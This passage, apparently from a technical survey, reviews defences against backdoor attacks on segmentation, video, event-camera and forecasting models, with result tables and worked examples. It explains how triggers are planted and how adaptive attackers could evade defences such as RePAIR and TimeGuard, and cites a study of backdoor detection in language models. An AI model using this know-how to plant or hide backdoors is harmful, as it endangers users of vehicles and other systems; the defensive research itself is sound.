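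### Finding the pair of classes

For DeepLabV3+, a convolutional model, RePAIR uses features from the last stage of the backbone, the part of the network that extracts them. For each class, it averages the features of all the pixels that the model labels as that class. It then assigns each pixel to the class whose average is closest to the pixel's features. If the closest average is "car" but the head predicts "road", the pixel counts as evidence for a backdoor from car to road. When RePAIR tests an image, it excludes that image from the averages.

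SegFormer spreads this information over several layers. RePAIR measures how closely a pixel's features in each selected layer resemble the averages for the two classes, then uses a small logistic regression to combine these measurements. The regression learns from the model's own labels, so the defender still doesn't have to annotate any data.

Ordinary mistakes also produce contradictions, but Brosch and Maag prove that the correct pair still scores highest if the attack raises its score enough to outweigh both the natural confusion between other classes and the error from using a limited number of images. For example, suppose ordinary mistakes make 0.2% of pixels look like cars labelled as road and 1% look like pavement labelled as road. If the attack adds 3 percentage points to the car-road pair, that pair scores 3.2%, compared with 1% for the pavement-road pair.

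The proof covers a single score, while the working system combines several kinds of evidence and does nothing if no pair has a clear lead. But the example shows why it matters how many images in the pool contain the trigger. If only one in ten did, the attack would add 0.3 points instead of 3, and the wrong pair would lead, 1% to 0.5%. If none did, there may be little for the system to find.

Brosch and Maag do not report how many triggered images their pools contained. A defender who builds the pool from the poisoned training data would have many triggered images, but one who downloads a finished model and collects ordinary street scenes might have none. RePAIR could then stay inactive until after the first attack.

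### Screening the reference images

The correction needs examples of what the victim class normally looks like, and triggered images in the pool would contaminate them. For instance, if many of the pixels labelled as road actually belong to attacked cars, the average for "road" shifts towards "car".

RePAIR rejects an image if the features show very little evidence of the victim class where that evidence should be strong. It also rejects an image with a moderate loss of evidence and an unusually strong shift towards the target class. It never readmits a rejected image to increase the number of images. If fewer than 24 images remain, or if they cover less than 75% of the classes, RePAIR makes no corrections.

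Brosch and Maag call the remaining images "safety-approved" rather than clean, because some triggered images could still pass. An attack that barely changes the features would be the most likely to go undetected.

### Correcting selected pixels

When a new image arrives, RePAIR first marks pixels that have victim features and a target label. It then applies further tests to pixels whose features are less clear. One test compares the target class's lead over the victim class with the same lead in similar reference pixels. In the earlier example, "road" leads "car" by 0.3 in the attacked pixel. If "road" trails "car" by 0.7 in similar reference pixels, the difference is 1.0, which is highly suspicious.

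For each marked pixel, RePAIR looks up reference pixels of the victim class with similar features. When measuring similarity, it ignores the direction that separates the two classes, because the attack may have moved the pixel along that direction. It then shifts the pixel's features towards those of the matching reference pixels and runs the rest of the model again.

If the output still favours the target class, RePAIR adjusts the two classes' raw scores, from which the model calculates the probabilities. Let $\ell_v$ and $\ell_t$ be the scores of the victim and target classes, and $m$ the lead that the victim class should have, which RePAIR sets from the reference images. The shortfall is

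$$d=\max\big(0,\ m-(\ell_v-\ell_t)\big)$$

The full correction adds $d/2$ to the victim's score and subtracts $d/2$ from the target's. This is the smallest balanced change that gives the required lead. RePAIR sometimes applies only part of the correction.

Suppose shifting the features had no effect and the pixel still has probabilities of 0.3 for "car" and 0.6 for "road". The raw "car" score minus the raw "road" score is $\ln(0.3/0.6)$, or −0.69. With a required lead of 1, the shortfall is 1.69, so the "car" score rises by 0.85 and the "road" score falls by the same amount. The new probabilities are about 0.66 and 0.24. The label is "car" again, although the probabilities have not returned to their original values of 0.8 and 0.1.

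Shifting the features of one pixel can affect its neighbours, so RePAIR finishes by restoring the original label of any unmarked pixel that the repair has changed to the target class. The reference search and the second run through part of the model take extra time for each image, but Brosch and Maag give no running times, so it isn't clear whether RePAIR can keep up with a vehicle camera.

### A limit on the remaining attack success

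Brosch and Maag derive an upper limit on how much of an attack can survive. A triggered victim pixel can end up with the target label in three ways. RePAIR may fail to mark an attacked pixel, it may mark the pixel but fail to correct it, or it may give the target label to a pixel that had a different label before. If $S_0$ is the attack success rate before the repair and $S_1$ the rate afterwards, then

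$$S_1\le S_0\,\big[\eta+(1-\eta)\,\varepsilon\big]+\delta$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of successfully attacked pixels that RePAIR doesn't mark, $\varepsilon$ is the share of the marked ones that keep the target label, and $\delta$ is the share of victim pixels that newly receive it. The formula gives only a bound because an unmarked pixel may still lose the target label when the repair alters its neighbours.

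If RePAIR has found the right pair of classes, it marks every attacked pixel whose features still indicate the victim class. The missed share $\eta$ therefore can't exceed the share of attacked pixels that have lost this evidence. Suppose an attack succeeds on 95% of car pixels, 3% of those have lost the evidence, the correction fails on 2% of marked pixels, and no new errors appear. The remaining success rate is at most

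$$0.95\times(0.03+0.97\times0.02)=0.047$$

or 4.7%. Brosch and Maag don't report measured values of $\eta$ or $\varepsilon$, so their results can't show how close the limit is to what happens in practice. Its main use is to identify what the defence depends on.

### Eight attacks on Cityscapes

Brosch and Maag compared RePAIR with four other defences on DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer. The attackers had poisoned 10% of the training data. The table gives the attack success rate on DeepLabV3+ after each defence except pruning, which had almost no effect. The last row gives the mean clean mIoU.

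| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Segment Cleanse | Anti-Backdoor Learning | RePAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon close to the car | 88.56% | 56.36% | 0.36% | 83.94% | 1.18% |
| Cartoon with random label changes | 97.41% | 12.35% | 0.89% | 94.55% | 1.01% |
| Motorcycle | 86.23% | 84.54% | 86.23% | 1.12% | 1.51% |
| Chequered patch | 60.83% | 6.31% | 0.75% | 0.78% | 1.10% |
| BADSEG, car to road | 95.49% | 13.42% | 3.31% | 17.29% | 2.35% |
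| BADSEG, car to person | 97.03% | 81.91% | 94.20% | 90.36% | 1.00% |
| BADSEG, road to car | 96.87% | 86.36% | 96.85% | 86.19% | 0.46% |
| BADSEG, pavement to road | 96.82% | 97.69% | 36.95% | 92.17% | 7.86% |
| Mean clean mIoU | 0.733 | 0.377 | 0.741 | 0.410 | 0.745 |

RePAIR was the only defence that worked against all eight attacks, though it was not the best in every row. Its weakest result was on pavement relabelled as road. The two surfaces look alike, so some of the remaining 7.86% may be ordinary confusion rather than a surviving backdoor.

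Segment Cleanse worked very well against the cartoon and the chequered patch, which are the kind of small fixed patterns that trigger inversion is good at finding. The attack success rate for the motorcycle was the same as with no defence, and for road relabelled as car it was almost the same. The search probably found no backdoor in those models, so the repair had little or no effect. On SegFormer, Segment Cleanse lowered attack success by at most 14 percentage points.

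Fine-tuning and Anti-Backdoor Learning seem to have reduced accuracy more than a careful defender would accept. Fine-tuning on clean data shouldn't halve a model's mIoU, and a defender who saw this would try a lower learning rate. Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced accuracy far less in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Brosch and Maag's version ended with five passes of unlearning and no recovery training, which may explain much of the loss. Better settings might narrow RePAIR's advantage in accuracy, but they could also leave more of the backdoor in place.

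On SegFormer, RePAIR reduced attack success to zero for six of the eight attacks and to at most 0.54% for the other two. However, the two cartoon attacks were weak even before any defence. They succeeded on only 26% to 29% of car pixels, whereas Lan and colleagues had reached 96% to 98% at the same poisoning rate with a smaller SegFormer. The results for the other six attacks are more convincing, because five of those attacks had succeeded more than 85% of the time before the defence.

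### The cost in accuracy, and what the scores leave out

RePAIR lowered the mean clean mIoU of eight backdoored SegFormer models from 0.758 to 0.723. The highest score fell from 0.803 to 0.771, but the lowest rose from 0.483 to 0.531. A clean SegFormer scores 0.805, so an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed at least the weakest backdoored model. RePAIR seems to have corrected some of that model's errors on clean images while adding errors to better models.

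The success rates of zero may be a sign of the same problem. In Lan and colleagues' tests, a DeepLabV3 model with no backdoor mislabelled 0.13% of car pixels as road. A repaired SegFormer that never makes this mistake may be changing "road" to "car" too often, which would mislabel some real road in clean images.

Brosch and Maag's measurements also don't show whether RePAIR restores the correct labels to victim pixels. Attack success counts only victim pixels that have the target label. If RePAIR changed a car pixel from "road" to "building", the attack would count as stopped although the label was still wrong. Their mIoU on triggered images leaves out the victim pixels, so it doesn't reveal such errors either.

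So the published scores don't show how many car pixels were labelled "car" again. Most of them probably were, because the method moves pixels towards the victim class. That figure would be the segmentation equivalent of the true detection rate. It is important for vehicles because the software would treat a car labelled "building" as a stationary obstacle.

### Pascal VOC and ADE20K

RePAIR did less well on PASCAL VOC, where the attacks relabelled people as background. Only two of the five attacks were strong without the defence. On DeepLabV3+, RePAIR cut the success rate of the chequered-patch attack from 99.71% to 8.51% and that of the BADSEG attack from 92.14% to 19.67%. On SegFormer, it cut both from over 95% to 0.5% or less.

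Brosch and Maag attribute the difficulty to the dataset's "background" class, which contains everything outside the 20 named object classes. Grass, walls and sky have little in common, so an average of their features describes none of them well. Models also confuse people with background even without an attack, so the attacked pair stands out less. Brosch and Maag report the clean mIoU after the repair, 0.582 for DeepLabV3+ and 0.762 for SegFormer, but not before it, so the loss in accuracy is unknown.

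Without a defence, the other three attacks succeeded on only 5% to 16% of victim pixels. Two of these were the cartoon attacks, which succeeded 98% of the time for Lan and colleagues on DeepLabV3 with the same share of poisoned images. The amount of training data may be one reason for the difference. Lan and colleagues used an extended set of 10,582 images, so poisoning 10% gave them over 1,000 poisoned examples. Poisoning 10% of the standard set of 1,464 images that Brosch and Maag describe would give about 146.

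On ADE20K, a collection of varied scenes with 150 classes, no attack succeeded on more than 5% of victim pixels. Brosch and Maag therefore did not apply RePAIR there, since lowering a rate that small would prove nothing. This is sensible, but nobody knows how well RePAIR would find the right pair of classes among ADE20K's 22,350 possibilities, compared with 342 in Cityscapes.

### An attacker who erases the evidence

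RePAIR depends on features that still indicate the victim class after the attack. An attacker who controls the training could try to remove this information by adding a penalty that grows with the distance between the features of a triggered car and the average features of road. The model would then learn to give the triggered car features like those of road before the head classifies them.

This would weaken RePAIR at two points. The search for the pair of classes relies on contradictions between features and labels, so it might find no clear pair and leave the defence inactive. Even with the right pair, the main test would mark few pixels. Suppose 60% of the attacked pixels in the earlier example had lost their evidence instead of 3%. The limit on the remaining attack success would rise from 4.7% to

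$$0.95\times(0.60+0.40\times0.02)=0.58$$

and if all of them had lost it, the limit would be 95%, the same as with no defence. The attack might do less well than that, because RePAIR's additional tests could still catch pixels whose features or probabilities look unusual next to the reference images.

Brosch and Maag did not test such an attack. All eight attacks in their comparison are older than RePAIR, and none was designed to evade it. The defender could respond by reading features from earlier layers, which the attacker might not have altered, but early layers describe edges and textures more than classes. The attacker's extra training penalty could also make the backdoor less reliable or reduce clean accuracy, though only an experiment can show by how much.

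An attacker who can only poison the data could also choose several victim classes, whereas RePAIR identifies only one victim class and one target class. Abbasi and colleagues trained a model that relabelled cars, people and riders as road, with a success rate of at least 98% for each. If RePAIR identified the pair "car to road" in this model, its correction would not target the people and riders. The comparison on Cityscapes used one victim class at a time, so this case also remains untested.

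## Defending models that work on video

A defender can check a video by inspecting each frame separately, reducing the clip to one summary such as its average frame, or examining how the picture changes over time. Inspecting frames separately is the simplest option because it works with any image defence, and it can find a patch that stays in one corner. A summary takes little compute and suits defences that take a single input of fixed size. But if the trigger is a change over time, the defender has to compare frames.

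### A trigger that disappears from the average

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100, on a scale of 0 to 255, throughout a clip of 16 frames. An attacker adds 1 to the brightness in the odd frames and subtracts 1 in the even frames.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Average of 16 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pixel | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Triggered pixel | 101 | 99 | 101 | 99 | 100 |

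The average is the same in both clips, so no defence that reads only the average can find this trigger. A single frame doesn't help much either, because nothing in frame 1 indicates that the pixel should be 100 rather than 101. To find the trigger, the defender can reverse the sign of every second frame before averaging:

$$A=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(-1)^{t+1}x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the brightness in frame $t$ and $T$ is the number of frames. $A$ is 0 for the clean pixel and 1 for the triggered one. The measure works even when camera noise is much stronger than the trigger. If the trigger covers 20 by 20 pixels, the defender can average over 6,400 values (400 pixels in 16 frames). Independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 then gives the average a standard deviation of $4/\sqrt{6400}=0.05$, so the triggered value of 1 is 20 standard deviations from zero.

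Detection is harder in real video because moving objects and flickering lamps also change the brightness. The defender also has to look for the right kind of change. For example, if the attacker adds 1 in the first eight frames and subtracts 1 in the last eight, the ordinary average stays at 100 and $A$ stays at 0.

The check also has to use the same frames that the model reads. If the model reads only every second frame, the alternating trigger becomes a constant +1 and may no longer work.

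### The 2020 tests on video classifiers

The first backdoor defences tested on video came from image classification. Zhao and colleagues tried three of them on an I3D model trained on UCF-101, against their own clean-label attack, which uses a flickering patch.

Data augmentation, which randomly crops, rotates or drops frames during training, reduced attack success from 82% to 56%. Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored model an anomaly index below 2, so it missed the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues explain that the patterns Neural Cleanse recovers affect the network's features much as their patch does, so no class stands out.

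Spectral Signatures, which filters out training examples whose internal features stand out from the rest of their class, did far better. It removed 28 of the 30 poisoned clips in the target class and only 2 of the 71 clean ones.

The test was easier than filtering would be in practice. The filter removed exactly 30 clips, the number that were poisoned, but a real defender would not know that number. A defender who also did not know the target class would have to remove about 30 clips from each of the 101 classes, losing nearly a third of the data.

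Zhao and colleagues did not retrain the model on the filtered data, so they have not shown that the attack would survive the filter. They argue that it would, because it still succeeds more than 40% of the time when less than 1% of the data is poisoned. But the lowest rate they report, 0.1% of the training data, is about ten clips, and the filter left two poisoned clips.

### Triggers in each frame and across the clip

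Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) published a larger comparison three years later, in *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*. They tested eight defences on SlowFast, another action-recognition model, using 32-frame clips from UCF-101. They used six triggers. Five came from work on images, and they added these to each frame separately. The sixth changes some of the wave patterns that make up the whole clip, including how the clip changes over time, so no single frame contains the full trigger. The attacker poisoned 20% of the clips and changed their labels.

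The table gives the Neural Cleanse index for the target class, and a value above 2 counts as a detection. STRIP's cut-off wrongly flagged 15% of clean clips. The last three columns show attack success. The Neural Cleanse repair retrains the model using the trigger that its search recovers.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse index | Triggered clips STRIP caught | No defence | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse repair |
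|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 134.1 | 93.5% | 98.6% | 61.7% | 49.3% |
| Blended second image | 173.1 | 96.8% | 99.4% | 92.9% | 84.9% |
| Striped pattern | 269.2 | 98.8% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 22.9% |
| Slight warping | 166.7 | 24.5% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 1.1% |
| Faint wave pattern in each frame | 3.4 | 24.9% | 83.4% | 8.0% | 0.7% |
| Faint wave pattern across the clip | 0.1 | 25.7% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 97.9% |

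Neural Cleanse easily found the ordinary patch, although it had missed the specially computed patch of Zhao and colleagues. A defence's success against simple patches therefore does not reliably predict its success against a more careful attacker.

Li and colleagues attribute their trigger's success to its spread over time. The last two rows of the table support this for Neural Cleanse, because both triggers are faint wave patterns that differ mainly in whether they extend across frames. The repair left attack success unchanged at 97.9%, probably because the search had found nothing to remove. STRIP failed for a different reason, since it did equally badly on the two faint triggers in separate frames. It seems to miss triggers that are too weak to survive blending with another clip.

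The other defences were also unreliable:

- **Tabor and PT-RED**, which also search for triggers, missed the trigger that spans the clip, with indices of 0.2 and 1.6. Tabor gave the faint pattern in separate frames an index of 1.9, which is also a miss, although Li and colleagues write that the detection methods caught every attack except theirs.
- **Activation Clustering**, which splits each class's training examples into two groups by their internal features, found none of the poisoned clips for four of the six triggers and at most 35% for the others.
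- **Neural Attention Distillation**, which fine-tunes the model to imitate a cleaner copy of itself, cut attack success to about 2% or less for warping and the faint pattern in separate frames. It left the other four at 86% or more.
- **DBD**, which trains the model in separate stages to keep poisoned labels from shaping its features, reduced ordinary accuracy to between 22% and 47%. Most of the backdoors survived.

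The study also found that the backdoor responded to changes at lower frequencies than those used in training, so a defender might set it off without knowing the exact trigger. For example, they could add slow, faint brightness changes to clean clips and check whether the model's predictions for many of them switch to the same class. Li and colleagues suspect that the response to lower frequencies could make a backdoored model easier to detect, but they did not test this.

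A full search over possible wave patterns is less practical. Li and colleagues considered UNICORN, which searches for triggers in transformed versions of the input, and found that it required too much computation to run on video. They concluded in 2023 that no feasible defence existed for complex triggers on complicated datasets.

### What event cameras show about the time axis

The clearest comparison between defences that keep the time axis and defences that collapse it uses event cameras. Instead of recording frames, each pixel in an event camera reports when its brightness changes and whether it rises or falls. Spiking neural networks suit this data because their artificial neurons build up input over time and fire when it passes a threshold, so the effect of the same events can depend on whether they arrive together.

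Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Poisoning*, planted a backdoor by changing only when events occur. They divided each recording into 16 time steps and tried three triggers. The first packs every event into one step, the second moves events into the first four steps, and the third shifts the whole recording by eight steps, with the end wrapping round to the beginning. Each pixel keeps the same total number of events as in the clean recording.

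The attack is clean-label. On five of the six combinations of dataset and network, at least one trigger succeeded every time, but the shifted recording rarely worked as a trigger. Clean accuracy sometimes fell sharply, in one case from 93% to about 70%, and a user who knew what accuracy to expect would notice.

The detection rates below allow 1% false alarms, so a check that guessed at random would catch 1% of triggered recordings.

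| Defence | How it treats time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP on summed events | Adds up all the steps first | 1% caught |
| STRIP on separate steps | Keeps the steps but scores only the final prediction | At most 8% caught |
| Spectral Signatures | Averages the network's features over time | Caught every single-step burst for two of the six combinations, unreliable on the rest |
| Neural Cleanse, constant pattern | Uses the same pattern in every step | Identified the target class in 2 of 18 networks |
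| Neural Cleanse, pattern over time | Searches for a change in strength between steps | Recovered a burst for all six combinations |
| Event counts per step | Compares the share of events in each step | Caught 100% of the first two triggers and 93–94% of shifted recordings |

STRIP's second version shows that keeping the time axis in the input isn't enough. Blending in another recording hides the change in timing, and the entropy score doesn't measure timing. The Neural Cleanse search over time is more promising, but Riaño and colleagues did not run it on clean networks, which might also respond to a burst, so it is not yet a working test for backdoors.

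The researchers designed the event-count detector themselves, and it doesn't need the network. It calculates the share of a recording's events that falls in each time step, then measures how concentrated the events are and how far the shares differ from those of clean recordings. If the events are evenly spread, each of the 16 steps has 6.25% of them. Moving them evenly into the first four steps raises the largest share to 25%, and moving them all into one step raises it to 100%. The detector flags a recording if any of its five measures exceeds the 99th percentile for clean data.

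These measures suit the triggers they were tested on, but Riaño and colleagues warn that the results don't show robustness to an attacker who keeps the measured values unchanged. In the toy example, the attacker could add 1 to half the pixels and subtract 1 from the other half, then reverse the signs in the next frame. The total brightness of every frame would stay the same, so a detector that used only totals would miss the trigger.

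Event data also differs from ordinary video in ways that favour this detector. The recordings are short, and two of the three datasets come from still images shown to an event camera, so the clean recordings have fairly regular timing. In ordinary video, the amount of change depends on the scene, the lighting and the camera's movement, so normal clips vary far more and a detector would need looser limits. The closest equivalent of the attack in ordinary video is reordering the frames, which also leaves their average unchanged. A viewer would probably notice reordered frames, while a change in the timing of events is hard to see.

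### Cleaning frames without breaking the motion

A defender can also clean the video before the model processes it. If the model is a tracker, cleaning must not change how an object appears to move, because the tracker follows the object by searching near its last known position. Suppose a pedestrian moves 3 pixels to the right in each frame and the defence randomly shifts each frame by up to 4 pixels to either side. The shifts of two neighbouring frames can differ by up to 8 pixels, so the pedestrian may seem to move anywhere from 5 pixels left to 11 pixels right.

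A defender who shifts every frame of a clip by the same amount can subtract that shift from the tracker's boxes afterwards. But a constant shift does little against a trigger that works in any position. Changing colours or adding noise doesn't move objects, but it may not disrupt the trigger either.

Averaging each frame with the next would completely cancel the alternating trigger in the toy example, but it would also blur anything that moves. An object travelling 6 pixels per frame would appear as two half-strength copies, 6 pixels apart, and the tracker could lock on to either.

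Li, Zhong and colleagues concluded in 2022 that their few-shot tracking backdoor resists potential defences. The damage can outlast the trigger because a tracker searches only a limited area. If the trigger makes it lose a pedestrian for a few frames, the pedestrian may have left that area by the time the trigger disappears, and clean frames alone won't help the tracker find them again. After a suspicious frame, the defender should therefore restart the tracker from the last trusted position and search a wider area.

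Cleaning can also fail because a model skips frames. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, tested eleven cleaning methods on language models that answer questions about video. Their attacks hide harmful scenes from the model without changing it, so they are not backdoors. One attack puts a scene between the frames that the model samples, so cleaning the sampled frames can't recover it.

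One of the eleven methods, VideoPure, was designed for video. It cleans all the frames of a clip together and uses the motion between neighbouring frames to keep them consistent. It restored detection in only 3.4% of the videos whose harmful content the models had missed, compared with an average of 4.2% for the ten image methods. Zhu and colleagues explain that the models sample only 32 frames from each video. In a five-minute video, those frames are almost ten seconds apart, so the motion that VideoPure estimates between them is meaningless.

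The same problem would affect any backdoor defence that relies on smooth motion. The defender should run such a defence on the original video, before the model samples frames from it, although this means processing many more frames.

### Segmentation models with a memory

SAM2, the video version of the Segment Anything Model, stores features from earlier frames in a memory and uses them to process each new frame. This helps it follow an object that is briefly hidden, but it could also carry an error from one frame into later ones.

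Suppose a model stores features from the last six frames and a trigger appears only in frame 10. Even if the defender detects the trigger immediately, the features from frame 10 can influence the output up to frame 16. The model can also store errors caused by those features, which can extend the effect beyond frame 16. A defence that rejects frame 10 therefore also has to delete what the model stored from it.

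In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested five defences on SAM2 with DAVIS, a collection of short videos in which objects are outlined in detail. Their backdoor, BadVSFM, makes the model return an empty mask when a patch is present, but the attacker has to control the training. Ordinary poisoning with the same patch succeeded in at most 3.5% of frames, so a downloaded model is a greater risk here than a few bad training videos.

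Users of SAM2 can mark an object with a point, a box or a full mask of its outline. The table shows the share of triggered frames in which the model returned an empty mask.

| Defence | Point | Box | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10% of the data | 97.8% | 98.4% | 44.1% |
| Pruning 30 channels | 98.2% | 96.6% | 42.4% |
| PGBD, which adjusts internal activations | 91.5% | 91.9% | 45.3% |
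| Spectral Signatures | 97.9% | 88.8% | 53.2% |
| STRIP | 97.9% | 92.2% | 53.0% |

No defence lowered attack success by more than about six percentage points, and several raised it. With point prompts, fine-tuning on 10% of the data raised mIoU on clean videos from 0.556 to 0.784, although Zhang and colleagues say that fine-tuning mostly harms normal segmentation. A defender could easily take the higher mIoU as a sign that the repair had worked, when the backdoor had become slightly stronger.

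The figures for STRIP and Spectral Signatures are harder to interpret. Both methods are designed to flag suspicious examples, but Zhang and colleagues report only attack success and accuracy afterwards, not how many triggered or clean videos each method flagged. Spectral Signatures also needs the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a finished model would not have.

Marking the object with a full mask gave more protection than any of the defences, because the model then starts from the object's true outline. But this protection is unreliable. With a faint blended trigger, the attack succeeded despite the mask in 66% of frames on SAM2 and 89% on BioSAM2, a version of SAM2 adapted to medical video.

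The tests don't show how long SAM2's memory prolongs an attack, since every frame in the triggered videos contained the patch. To measure this, a tester could put the patch in only one frame and count how many later frames SAM2 segments incorrectly, then repeat the test with that frame deleted from the memory.

### TimeGuard: a training defence built around time

None of the defences tested on video classifiers and SAM2 was designed for video backdoors. Zhang and colleagues call for defences tailored to video segmentation, and Riaño and colleagues want time-aware defences for event data rather than adaptations of image methods. Work on forecasting offers an example of how to design such a defence.

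A forecasting model predicts the next values of several measurements, or channels, from their recent history. The PEMS03 dataset, for example, contains traffic readings from many road sensors. In a backdoor attack, the attacker inserts a trigger into some channels of the training data and follows it with a false pattern. When the trigger appears later, the model predicts that pattern.

*TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 existing defences to forecasting and found two main reasons why they fall short. One is that the attacker usually alters only some of the channels, 30% in the main tests, so the normal channels dilute any score for the whole example. The same problem arises when one object among many in a street scene is attacked.

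The other reason is that poisoned examples don't keep an unusually low loss. Training examples are overlapping windows, each with 12 past steps and 12 future steps, so a single altered step appears in 24 of them. Many windows then contain only part of the trigger or the false pattern, which makes clean and poisoned examples harder to tell apart. Video models that train on overlapping clips could have the same problem.

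TimeGuard decides separately for each channel which windows the model may learn from. The defender

1. trains a second model to predict the past from the future, and selects the 20% of windows in each channel with the lowest error;
2. measures how closely each window resembles its nearest neighbours, and selects the 20% that are least alike;
3. trains the forecasting model for 10 passes on the windows that are in both selections;
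4. gradually expands the selection to half of the data over another 90 passes, choosing windows that are both distinctive and easy to predict.

The first step relies on the direction of time. The attacker links a trigger to the false pattern that follows it, but that link need not hold when time is reversed.

The second step relies on repetition, because poisoned windows tend to look alike. For window $x_i$, the score is

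$$S(x_i)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\in N_K(i)}\big(1-r(x_i,x_j)\big)$$

where $N_K(i)$ is the set of its $K$ nearest neighbours and $r$ is a correlation that gives most weight to the moments around the boundary between past and future. If a poisoned window has an average correlation of 0.98 with its neighbours, its score is 0.02. A clean window with an average correlation of 0.85 scores 0.15, so TimeGuard would prefer it.

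The fourth step combines this score with the loss. When the selection is due to reach 40% of the windows, for instance, TimeGuard might take the most distinctive 60% and then keep the two-thirds of those with the lowest loss. This would exclude a poisoned window that is easy to predict but has many near-copies.

### How well TimeGuard works

Nguyen and colleagues measured how far the forecast on triggered inputs was from the attacker's false pattern, so larger numbers are better. The Random attack uses one fixed trigger, while BackTime computes a different trigger for each input. PDB was the best of the older training defences, but it needs some data known to be clean. The last column shows how TimeGuard changed the ordinary forecasting error. All figures are averages over three models.

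| Dataset and attack | No defence | PDB | TimeGuard | Change in ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Random | 17.8 | 54.7 | 104.7 | +2% |
| Traffic, BackTime | 14.2 | 22.4 | 39.3 | +3% |
| Weather, Random | 15.0 | 91.2 | 177.6 | −6% |
| Weather, BackTime | 15.9 | 56.4 | 66.5 | −0.5% |
| Electricity equipment, Random | 1.06 | 2.97 | 6.48 | +8% |
| Electricity equipment, BackTime | 0.81 | 1.42 | 1.44 | +14% |

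TimeGuard moved the forecast furthest from the attacker's pattern in every row of the results table, without using any clean data. According to the abstract, ordinary error stays within 5%. This holds for the traffic and weather data but not for the electricity data, where TimeGuard was barely better than PDB against BackTime.

A forecast far from the attacker's pattern can still be wrong. On the traffic data, the model's normal error is about 18, and a distance of 104.7 from the attacker's pattern doesn't show that the error has returned to that level. For a vehicle or a power grid, a very wrong forecast could be as harmful as the one the attacker wanted.

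Separating the channels mattered most. When Nguyen and colleagues selected whole windows instead, the distance on the traffic data fell to 16.1 for Random and 14.9 for BackTime, about the same as with no defence. Choosing windows in the fourth step by loss alone reduced the distance to 76.4 and 22.9. Leaving out the prediction of the past, the most distinctively time-based part of the method, barely changed either figure in these tests.

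TimeGuard was also tested against an attacker who knew the method and made the poisoned windows less alike and easier to predict in reverse. It still doubled the distance from the false pattern, from 15.3 to 30.6, but this was less than the 39.3 it reached against ordinary BackTime. Making the windows less alike also weakened the attack slightly, which fits a simplified mathematical model in the paper, in which a backdoor works best when its poisoned examples resemble one another. Training took 58% longer than normal, but the finished model runs at its usual speed.

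### Adapting the method to video

The most useful idea for video is to judge small parts of each example separately. With a fixed surveillance camera, a defender could divide the picture into regions and treat each as a channel. A moving camera makes this harder, because an object passes through many regions and the same region shows different things at different times. Comparing objects along their paths might work better, but the defender would first need a tracker they trust.

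TimeGuard can ignore a poisoned channel and still learn from the others because a forecasting model has a separate correct answer for every channel. An action-recognition model has only one label for the whole clip. If the attacker has changed that label, ignoring the region with the trigger leaves the false label in place, so the defender has to discard the clip. Models that predict future frames, or that return a box or mask for each object, are more like forecasting models. A first test could use one of these models on video from a fixed camera and compare the repaired output with both the correct output and the attacker's target.

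## Testing whether a defence works

A defence's published success rate depends on how strong the attack was and what the researchers counted. A tester can control for this by first confirming that the attack works, then measuring harm and recovery separately, testing clean inputs, varying the trigger, letting the attacker adapt to the defence, and finally measuring the resources the defence uses. A test of a scanner also needs enough models and a threshold fixed in advance.

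### Confirm that the attack works

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett and colleagues found that older disappearance attacks often failed to hide objects. They put a blue square on one object at a time in COCO images and counted the object as hidden if the detector no longer gave it a box with the correct class and an IoU of at least 0.5. The table gives the share of objects hidden. Align is an older attack that adds triggers to the background of training images without changing the labels.

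| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues' attack | 29% | 44% | 98% |
| The same, with the objects' labels deleted | 35% | 40% | 97% |
| Align | 33% | 38% | 32% |
| Align, with triggers of random size in training | 55% | 62% | 80% |
| *BadDet+* | 97% | 98% | 98% |

Two of the older attacks hid at least 97% of objects from DINO. Dunnett and colleagues later repeated their claim that poisoned data alone is unreliable for hiding objects, but that claim is too broad for DINO.

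The older attacks looked stronger partly because researchers judged them by mAP on triggered images. Luo and colleagues' attack reduced FCOS's mAP to 0.049, although the detector missed only 29% of the objects. The attack gives poisoned objects labels of zero height and width, and Dunnett and colleagues found that the detector then produces duplicate boxes and small phantom boxes near the objects. If a test set has one object and ten phantom boxes score higher than the correct box, the average precision is 1/11, or about 0.09, even though the detector found the object. Some of the gap between the mAP and the miss rate may also come from the test images, because the mAP test puts a trigger on every object at once.

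A weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. Suppose a defence rescues 30% of the objects that an attack hides. On FCOS, it would leave 20% of the triggered objects hidden under Luo and colleagues' attack, but 68% under the *BadDet+* attack.

The tester should therefore run the attack on the undefended model first, and put the same triggers in front of a clean model to see how many objects the patch hides just by covering them. If $S_0$ is the attack success rate without the defence, $S_1$ the rate with it and $S_c$ the rate on the clean model, the share of the backdoor's effect that the defence removed is

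$$R=\frac{S_0-S_1}{S_0-S_c}$$

With rates of 97%, 40% and 5%, $R$ is 0.57/0.92, or 62%. When $S_0$ is close to $S_c$, as it probably was for the failed attacks on ADE20K, the test can't show anything about the defence.

Testing a scanner only on strong backdoors can also be misleading. Yan et al. (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that detection depended heavily on how intensely the attacker had trained the model on poisoned data. Backdoors trained more gently or more aggressively than the default were much harder to find. Nobody has published the same experiment for object detectors, but a tester can vary the training intensity and report results for each level of attack success.

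### Measure harm and recovery separately

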